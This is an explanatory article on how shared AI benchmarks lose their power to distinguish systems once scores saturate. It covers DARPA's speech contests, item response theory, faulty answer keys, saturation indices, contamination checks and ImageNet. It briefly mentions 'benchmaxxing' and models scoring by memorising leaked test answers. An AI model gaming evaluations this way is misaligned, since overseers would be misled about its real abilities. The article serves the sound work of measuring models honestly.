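# What happens to shared AI benchmarks and competitions once AI saturates them

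## What a shared test is for

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, mathematics problems to solve or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Some benchmarks are files that anyone can download and run at any time, while others are competitions with a date, a referee and a list of winners. Both kinds let many groups test their systems on the same tasks. Most of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, has judged its progress this way since the late 1980s.

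A benchmark becomes much less useful when the best systems all score about as high as the test allows. Researchers call this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found nearly half of them saturated. What a field loses depends on how it used the test. People use the same test to rank systems, to get many research groups working on a common problem, and to warn outsiders that a new ability is coming.

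### The common task method

Most benchmarks follow the common task method, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Anyone may use the training images to build a program by any method they like. The program then labels the evaluation images, which were not used to build it. The metric is the share of correct labels, and the leaderboard ranks programs by that share. In the strict version of the method, a referee keeps the evaluation set hidden from participants.

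Bill Highleyman laid out many of the principles of shared testing in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and he mailed his data to other researchers. The method became the norm only when a funder with money and authority insisted on it.

That funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had supported AI generously since the 1960s but had no good way to judge the results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes programme managers who lacked the technical training to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding largely stopped. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager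 with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

Charles Wayne, who had recently moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses recorded speech to estimate which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. BBN won by a margin so small that it could have been due to chance. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won clearly.

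The contest seems more likely to have helped the field's funding than hurt it, at least in speech. Money for speech research had been short since Pierce's letter, and *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Wayne with restarting it by emphasising evaluation, when no other sort of programme had a chance of being funded. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says instead that the 1987 result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and money. Koch and Peterson blame that wider slump on expert systems, rule-based programs that companies had oversold.

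*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, written by Pallett for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), shows some of what the organisers of the first test had to settle before a score could mean the same thing to two rival teams. About half of the recorded sentences went to training and the rest to testing. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, with none dropped or added. Percentages were calculated over all the sentences put in, so a team could not raise its score by declining the hard ones. For scoring, SAN-DIEGO counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. The original plan had 1,200 test sentences for each of two types of system, but the parties cut this to 100, partly because processing took so long.

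Pallett also forbade teams to run the test sentences repeatedly to tune their systems. He allowed exceptions, such as comparing different grammars, but conceded that reuse on that scale amounts to training on the test. Some of the grammars already reflected the complete list of sentences, including the test sentences. This problem is now called contamination, which means that a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them, so its score measures memory as well as skill.

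The usual defence is a private test set, which the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can train a system on it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, shows models' working on only ten public questions from FrontierMath, its test of hard mathematics. It also puts a CAPTCHA in front of its logs to stop web crawlers from collecting them for training data.

### Ranking, coordination and warning

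Suppose two speech systems get 97 and 98 of Pallett's 100 sentences right. A different hundred sentences might have reversed their order. To rank systems, a test needs enough spread that the gaps between the best ones are larger than the differences luck in the choice of items would produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka add the conditions under which a score carries over to new material. The test items should be independent of the systems (so no training on them) and drawn at random from a single population of possible items, and there should be enough of them. The score then estimates the system's average performance across that population, and a comparison between two systems depends less on which items were chosen.

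A ranking can be useful even if the scores behind it mean little outside the test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the order of systems carries over from one dataset to another far better than their scores do. Models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of objects and animals, as on ImageNet, a much larger photograph benchmark. Hardt is less confident about language models. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders don't know, and a weaker model can come out ahead because its training happened to include more material resembling the test. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them, which takes more work than reading a leaderboard.

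Coordination is a separate purpose of a shared test, and the 1987 speech recognition contest is still the clearest example. The camps in the field had argued for years without result, and linguists who favoured explicit rules dismissed the statistical systems as "dumb engineering". The contest counted correct words, a crude measure that people in the field knew gave a trivial word the same weight as a crucial one. The count still settled the argument because both sides had entered the same contest under the same rules.

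For that to happen, a test needs wide participation and a scorekeeper people trust. DARPA secured participation largely by offering money. It chose the problems, invited company laboratories to compete with universities, and tied grants to winning. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce and people entered. According to a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the common tasks began as a safeguard against fraud but also proved very good at letting researchers exchange methods quickly and making it easier for newcomers to join. Shared data helped in the same way. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes TIMIT, a speech dataset that DARPA paid for in 1986, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and a split into training and test parts. A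 small team could use such a dataset instead of finding and recording that many speakers itself.

Habit later replaced grants as the main reason researchers used shared benchmarks. A top score on a known benchmark became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning venues. Koch and Peterson think this agreement narrowed the field's research. Because the field valued accuracy above everything else, such as explanation or using less data, they argue, it concentrated on ever larger neural networks (programs built from many layers of simple, adjustable units) and neglected other lines of work. Whether or not they are right about that, their history suggests that researchers can coordinate very effectively around a measure they know to be poor.

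A shared test's value as a warning is mostly for people outside the field. Officials and the public, who cannot follow the research, can notice when a score near zero starts to climb. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Greg Burnham writes that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably already "ringing alarm bells" about AI's ability to break into computer systems. He also thinks that a comprehensive set of tests in AI research would be a leading indicator of AI that speeds up its own development. Such a set is hard to build because the most important research happens inside a few companies, where outsiders cannot see it, and because realistic tests need a lot of expensive computing.

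A ranking can do without a known link between the score and a real ability. A warning cannot. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general rule as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the benchmark result, $I$ is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and $A$ stands for the further assumptions that get from one to the other. Take the step from "this system solves 80% of a set of hacking exercises" to "this system could break into a hospital's network". $A$ then has to include the claim that the exercises resemble real networks, with their defenders and their odd old software, and that claim needs evidence of its own. The 1987 test had a small example of the gap. Besides the recorded sentences, visitors read 30 sentences aloud to the systems, some of them waiting for each answer before going on. In half an hour the systems got through three to five. A percentage of correct words on recordings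 would not have told a general how far off a usable machine was.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) complain in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers often skip this step and treat a high score on one dataset as progress in "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world and finds that the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. They argue that no finite set of questions can stand for a general ability. That seems right about the broadest claims, but narrower claims can still be justified with evidence. Developers can also raise benchmark scores without improving the underlying ability as much, a practice nicknamed "benchmaxxing".

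A test meant to give warning also has to detect an ability early, while systems still fail most of the items and nobody can yet put the ability to much use. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the test separates the leading systems. A test on which every system scores zero cannot rank them, but the first few correct answers may be the most important result it ever produces.

### Ceilings, saturation and stagnation

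Every test has a ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. The ceiling is often below 100%, because even a perfect system would lose marks to mistakes in the answer key or noisy measurement. A test is saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation differs from reaching human level because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, a test can still rank systems that have all overtaken people if their scores differ by more than chance.

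Stagnation, in which a test cannot tell the best systems apart although their scores are far below the ceiling, is harder to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology contest, teams tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all of the models did poorly. Such outcomes may be unpredictable, the sample may have been too small, or the data may have lacked the facts that mattered. Stagnation can also end abruptly. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models' scores stayed close together below the ceiling until a new kind of system did much better.

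Saturation and stagnation are easy to confuse because few benchmarks have a measured ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best recorded score instead. Their saturation index compares the gap between the leading models' scores with the expected noise, so it can be high even when those models all have similar, mediocre scores. Some benchmarks in the half they classify as saturated may therefore be stagnant.

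Saturation can be good news. If the test was valid, meaning that it measured the ability it was supposed to measure, a full score means the task is solved. Current methods read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, making about thirteen errors in ten thousand, and hardly anyone needs a more accurate program. In CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, a leap in the scores marked an advance that brought two of the entrants a Nobel Prize in 2024. The organisers of the early speech contests expected to have to replace their tests. They replaced the 1987 sentences with harder material after about five years, and NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach*, notes for a later contest in searching recorded speech, includes the instruction to "increase realism (and difficulty) each year".

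If the test was never valid, the same full score is misleading. Akhtar and Reuel call this the worst case, because people believe a question about an ability is settled when the test could not have settled it.

Some tests measure dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer or regulator has said that a system needs stronger safeguards, for example when it can give real help in making a biological weapon. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties its safeguards to these thresholds. A developer may argue that its model is below a threshold because the model fails a certain test. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, even if the model is not dangerous.

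## How a test loses its information

A question separates two systems only if one is more likely than the other to answer it correctly. Once every leading system gets a question right nearly every time, it no longer helps compare them, and neither does a question they all fail. Researchers can quantify this with item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around school and university exams. They now apply it to language models, treating the models as examinees and the benchmark's questions as items.

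### How much one question reveals

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model of 1960. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets it out for language models. Each system has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and the chance $p$ of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

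This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, and three and a half units raise it to 97%.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who sums up an AI model by its average score is relying on the Rasch model. If the total number of correct answers holds everything that the answers reveal about ability, then swapping a correct answer on one question for a correct answer on another must leave the estimate of ability unchanged. That is possible only if the odds of passing the two questions keep the same ratio at every level of ability, and only the Rasch model has this property.

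Fisher information measures how far a question narrows down a system's ability. In the Rasch model, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the system's chance of passing the question. It falls from 0.25 when the system passes half the time to 0.029 when it passes 97% of the time. Information adds up over questions, so a test made of the easier questions would need almost nine times as many to measure ability equally well.

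A test gives less information about ability near the top of its scale because the effect of extra ability on the score shrinks faster than the noise. One more unit of ability raises a score of 50% by 23 percentage points, but a score of 97% by less than two. On 200 questions, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance error) shrinks less, from about 3.5 points at 50% to 1.2 points at 97%.

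Questions differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. Discrimination, written $a$ in the two-parameter model, describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The model replaces $\theta-b$ with $a(\theta-b)$ in the formula for $p$, and the information becomes $a^2p(1-p)$. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits this model to eight safety benchmarks and finds that discrimination varies about tenfold within each. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, a question with three times the usual discrimination provides as much information at a 97% chance of success as an ordinary question does at 50%. The figure of a ninth therefore applies only when the questions compared have equal discrimination, and a test that looks saturated may still contain some useful questions.

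Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found a way to pick those questions out. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 language models. They then tested other models one question at a time, always choosing the question that would reveal the most about a model given the current estimate of its ability, much as some computerised exams do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, this method used a fiftieth of the questions and still gave steadier results than random selection, and better predictions of how models would rank on a related test. The tested models were fairly small and at various stages of training. For a frontier model, the method can only draw on whatever hard questions the test has.

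This account simplifies ability to a single number. Two models with the same total may have different strengths, and the LSIRM in the first paper adds a term for how well each model suits each question. But a single number is enough to explain the main effect. Difficulty stays fixed while ability grows, so $p$ moves towards 1 on one question after another and the test loses information.

### Wrong answers in the key

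The Rasch curve has an upper limit of 100%, but if a fraction $e$ of a test's questions have a wrong answer in the key, a system that always answers correctly scores at most $1-e$. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 of MMLU's questions and estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole exam, which would put its ceiling at about 93.5%. The errors were unevenly spread, and 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors. A model can score above such a ceiling by reproducing the key's mistakes, which would be a reason to suspect that it had seen the key.

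Nobody knows the highest score a benchmark allows until somebody checks its questions for errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be careful. Its later audit addressed errors in 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, so less carefully made benchmarks are unlikely to have far fewer errors.

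A low ceiling on a physics benchmark misled people about what models could do. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks. One was a set of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote in many fields. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, had all scored about 47% on the set, which looked like stagnation. The physicists found 86 of the questions defective. If a correct answer could never earn the mark on those, the ceiling was about 57%, and the models were close to it. On the remaining 116 questions, the same models scored 79%, 76% and 73%.

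Part of that jump may come from how the physicists chose which questions to review. They reviewed only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, and removing questions that a model fails tends to raise its score whether or not they are faulty. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a cleaner comparison because the physicists reviewed every question and used the same grader before and after. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

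An automatic grader can reject a correct answer even when the question and the key are sound. On a problem in another of the six benchmarks, about a rope around three balls of weight $P$, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The key listed the same quantity as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the grader gave the answer no credit. Of the 308 apparent errors the physicists traced across the six benchmarks, they attributed 194 to the question or its key, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

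### An index of saturation

Item-by-item answers are rarely public, so Akhtar and colleagues built their saturation index from the overall scores that leaderboards publish. They calculate it in five steps.

1. Take the five best scores, $s_1$ to $s_5$, as fractions, and the number of questions, $n$.
2. Replace $n$ by a smaller "effective" size, $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores:

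$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

4. Divide the gap by that error: $R = (s_1-s_5)/SE_\Delta$.
5. Convert the ratio into an index between 0 and 1: $S = \exp(-R^2)$.

The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9 up, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

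If a test has 200 questions and the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 91%, the effective size is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. This gives a standard error of 0.099, an $R$ of 0.30 and an index of 0.91, so the test counts as very highly saturated. If the formula uses all 200 questions instead, with the same scores, the standard error falls to 0.026, $R$ rises to 1.14 and the index drops to 0.27, which is low.

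The general rule is that switching from $\sqrt{n}$ to $n$ raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$. In the example that power is about 14, and for a test of 10,000 questions it would be 100. Akhtar and colleagues tried the switch on their own data, and only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same band. They defend the index on the ground that the benchmarks kept much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and that most of the moves were to a neighbouring band. They also print the inputs for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to redo the calculation:

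| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five change bands, three of them by two or more. So the index seems usable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but it is a poor basis for saying how many are saturated.

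For independent questions, the textbook formula uses $n$. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the largest would almost never look saturated. A better reason for counting fewer than $n$ is that questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will fail them together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters, and according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, these can be more than three times the usual ones. The square root inflates the error by a similar factor, 3.8, for a test of 200 questions, but by a factor of 10 for 10,000 questions, which seems hard to justify.

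Another reason is that the first and fifth models are chosen after the scores are known. Even five equally good models will get different scores. If their errors are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 2.3 times the standard error of one score, which makes $R$ about 1.6 and the index about 0.07. So with the full $n$, a test on which five models were equally good would usually be rated barely saturated.

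The bands are also easy to misread, because a benchmark with "low" saturation may still fail to separate the first model from the fifth. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when $R$ reaches 1.96, by which point the index has fallen to 0.02. The worked example has "low" saturation even with all 200 questions counted, yet its three-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be luck.

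### What sixty benchmarks show

Ott and colleagues (2022) charted 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, and found that a large fraction had quickly approached saturation. Progress on some of the others stalled and then jumped unpredictably, as The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* recounts. Ott and colleagues did not set a numerical criterion for saturation or analyse its causes, and Akhtar and colleagues later set out to do both.

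They collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers had published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept text-only tests with a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added a few to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each of the 60 benchmarks, including its age, its size and who had written the questions. With the default settings, 29 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

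The headline figure of nearly half depends heavily on using the square root of $n$ instead of $n$ itself. With the full $n$, any index below 0.9 would fall below 0.7 on a test with a dozen or more questions, so at most 14 of the 29 would keep a high index, and probably far fewer.

Age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. The association with size is partly built in, because the index is calculated using the number of questions, $n$. For a given gap between the scores, sixteen times as many questions doubles $R$. Larger tests do measure more finely, but the regression cannot be independent evidence that they do.

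The evidence on age is weaker than the abstract's phrase "rates increasing with age" suggests. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose only from 0.51 to 0.60, and the trend was not statistically significant. The association with age was clearer once the analysis accounted for other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to tests they have used for years. That may well happen, but the Rasch model suggests a more mundane explanation for the same result. Older tests were written for weaker models, so more of their questions are easy for today's models, even without any tuning. A single snapshot of 60 leaderboards can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also understate the effect of age, because developers drop exhausted tests from their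 reports and the sample favours tests that they still use.

Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is plausible, since experts can write harder questions, but crowdsourced tests were older on the whole, so the effect of authorship is hard to separate from that of age. The 28 multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as the 31 tests with free-form answers, although many researchers had expected guessing and elimination to make multiple-choice tests saturate sooner.

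Akhtar and colleagues write in their conference abstract that hiding the test data "shows no protective effect". Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support this claim. If hiding the questions protected benchmarks perfectly, none of the four would have saturated. But about half of all the benchmarks were unsaturated, so four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time. A simple count therefore could not have shown even perfect protection at the usual 5% significance level. The data are compatible with privacy having no effect and with it helping a great deal.

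Keeping a test private also would not obviously prevent saturation. Models cannot memorise the answers to a hidden test, but they can still get better at the task. If the best models all reach the top of a hidden test, observers can at least rule out memorisation, which makes the saturation easier to interpret.

### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

Nearly equal top scores can have four different causes. The models may have mastered the task. The test may have too few questions to show the differences between them. The questions may have been in the training data, or developers may have tuned the models to the test. Faulty questions may be keeping every score down. The saturation index is high in all four cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

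Mastery is the explanation people tend to assume, and the one that takes the most work to establish. If models have mastered a test, they should do equally well on new questions of the same kind, and their few remaining errors should disappear when somebody removes the faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks that the field had mostly written off as saturated. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to faults in the test. But some real failures remained, and on most of the cleaned tests no model of January 2025 got everything right. The failures also had patterns. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Models of that period had reached about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic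 problems, and people could easily blame the last 5% on the answer key.

Those models are nearly two years old, but the same method still finds weaknesses. After correcting the physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still mostly failed. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, and on all four attempts the model found the numbers correctly but gave the sum of their reciprocals. The physicists also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and by September 2026 the agents had fully solved none of them. So even a real plateau at the top of these tests shows mastery only of questions with a definite, known answer.

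If a test fails to separate models because it has too few questions, a better measurement will reveal the differences. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, and the top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. The first two belong to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at different settings. The first and third scores differ by two questions, while the standard error of the difference, by the textbook formula, is about two percentage points, or four questions. These scores therefore don't show which of the two models is better at science.

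Making better use of the existing questions would help too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error, which are the luck of which questions are on the test and the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again. Comparing two models question by question reduces the first, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Running each model many times and averaging the results reduces the second. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, if two models each solve about half and we compare only one overall score from each, the gap must be 11 points to be significant. With both improvements, two to four points are enough. If the ratios that Wang measured on MATH-500 held for the earlier example of 94% against 91%, the standard error of the gap would shrink from 2.6 points to less than one,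 and the gap would be significant.

Outsiders usually cannot make such comparisons, because a leaderboard gives one number per model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every question. This would also show which questions had become too easy for newer models. In the paper's data, many questions no longer challenged the 72 models released after June 2024.

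Contamination is the hardest of the four causes to prove from outside. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks. An investigator with access to the training data can search it for passages that overlap with the test. Without that access, they can reword the questions and see whether scores fall, or compare scores on questions written before and after the model's training cutoff. Some test makers also plant a canary, a unique string, in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files.

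Each check has gaps. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, reports that MMLU, MATH and two other widely used tests carry no canary. It also cites a detector meant to recognise training text from a model's internal activity. When a passage had occurred only once or twice in training, the detector scored 54 and 52 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The statistics of individual questions are only weak evidence of contamination. In *BenchMarker* (2026), contaminated MMLU questions had a lower estimated difficulty than clean ones (−0.42 against −0.06), as expected if models had memorised the answers, but on two other benchmarks the contaminated questions had a slightly higher estimated difficulty.

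The most promising remedy in *Excess Separability* has to start when a benchmark is made, with its makers withholding a random part of the questions and publishing the rest. Because the split is random, a model that does clearly better on the public questions has probably seen them. This comparison would miss tuning to the style of a test, since training a model on thousands of similar questions would raise its scores on both parts. Detecting such tuning takes a different test of the same ability.

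Faulty questions can be detected from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Under the Rasch model of test scores, an AI that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that weak AIs pass and strong ones fail breaks this rule, and often its answer key is wrong. Truong and colleagues used such patterns to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks and asked experts to review them. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Removing invalid questions can change a ranking drastically. On GSM8K, it moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top.

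This statistical method works less well on the questions that matter most at a plateau. If every model fails a question, there is no pattern of passes and failures to analyse, so an expert has to work out the answer. The causes can also occur together. OpenAI found that some tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, while scores on it increasingly reflected what models had seen in training. The faulty tasks lowered scores and the exposure raised them, so the plateau was a poor measure of the models' programming ability.

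## ImageNet: a contest that stopped when its task was solved

Researchers have scrutinised few tests as closely as ImageNet, so it is one of the easiest places to tell apart the causes of a plateau. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by what they show. From 2010 to 2017 a group of academics ran a yearly contest on part of it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The winning program got 28% of the test photographs wrong in the first year and 2.3% in the last. After the organisers ended the contest, researchers kept using the data, and some rebuilt the test, relabelled it and counted its mistakes.

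### How the contest worked

The contest followed the model of PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that began in 2005 and had about 20,000 images and 20 kinds of object in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the move to 1,000 kinds of object and nearly 1.5 million images, too many for a small team to label. They took photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to check whether each one showed the intended object.

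From 2012 on, the classification data stayed the same. Teams trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled images and could check them on another 50,000, the validation set. They ran the programs on 100,000 test images, whose labels the organisers kept secret, and submitted the answers. Under the rules for the last contest, a team could enter up to five algorithms, and changing an algorithm's settings did not make it a new one (ImageNet, 2017). These limits made it harder to tune a program to the hidden test by trial and error.

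A program gave five guesses for each image and was counted as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matched. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor and a lamp, while its label names only one object.

The organisers' slides for the final workshop, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give the winning error for each year and the number of entries across all the contest's tasks:

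| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 35 |
| 2011 | 26% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16% | 29 |
| 2013 | 12% | 81 |
| 2014 | 7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

People often compare these figures with a human error of about 5%, a number that comes from one person. Andrej Karpathy, one of the organisers, built a labelling page where a human could compete against the 2014 winner, with five guesses per image. One annotator practised at length on the validation images, then labelled 1,500 test images with example photographs of every class on the screen, and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator labelled 258 images and got 12.0% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues also gave an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, which the winning programs did not beat until 2017.

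*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result better than the human error rate of 5.1%, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People made many of their mistakes because they didn't know the classes, which include 120 breeds of dog, or forgot that a class existed. A larger experiment later supported the warning. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues spent a year comparing models with five trained people, and allowed an image to have several correct labels. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 classes of objects, which exclude animals and other living things, people were still 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model.

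### The jump of 2012

The 2010 and 2011 winners trained programs to classify images using features that researchers had designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges and colours in each part of a picture. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that applies the same small filters across an image. It had eight layers and learned its filters from the training photographs. It cut the winning error rate by about ten percentage points, compared with two the year before.

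Every later winner was a neural network too, and the number of entries nearly tripled in 2013. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) covers 67 models from a decade of image classification, and 64 of them were convolutional networks. The other three used Fisher vectors, a leading method before 2012. By 2019, the researchers could not find a public program that reproduced the old Fisher vector results, so they wrote their own, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure.

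As in the 1987 speech contest, rival methods had faced the same test under one referee, so a single public result could settle the argument. The size of the dataset probably mattered too, because a method that learns its own features needs far more examples than PASCAL VOC had provided. Improvements in network design that raised ImageNet scores usually helped on other tasks as well.

The 2012 result was also a warning that outsiders could understand. Quanta Magazine credits it with starting a "deep learning revolution". The improvement was easy to see partly because the error rate had been so high. The 2017 winner cut the remaining errors by 23%, a bigger proportional gain than the previous year's, but this lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. By then, an advance on the scale of 2012, which removed more than a third of the errors, would have changed the score by about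 one point.

### The end of the contest

The 2017 contest could still separate its best entries. The top four had error rates of 2.25%, 2.48%, 2.74% and 2.96%. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between the first two is about 0.07 points, so the gap of 0.23 points was probably not luck. But the gap was only 230 images, and it is hard to say how knowing the winner would have helped a user of either program.

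The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the ending, that the classification contest had served its purpose. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), the notice for the workshop that closed the series, puts it less bluntly and says the workshop will focus on "unanswered questions and directions for the future". The organisers wanted to pursue one of their original goals, comparing the contest's results with the vision systems that companies used, and they asked speakers about harder problems such as vision for robots.

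Saturation cannot be the whole reason the organisers stopped, because they also gave up two contests with plenty of room for improvement. In object detection, where a program has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, the best score was 0.73 out of 1, up from 0.66 the year before. In video, the best score for following objects from frame to frame was 0.64. The organisers passed all three contests to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When CASP, the protein contest, later had a similar success, its organisers continued it with new questions.

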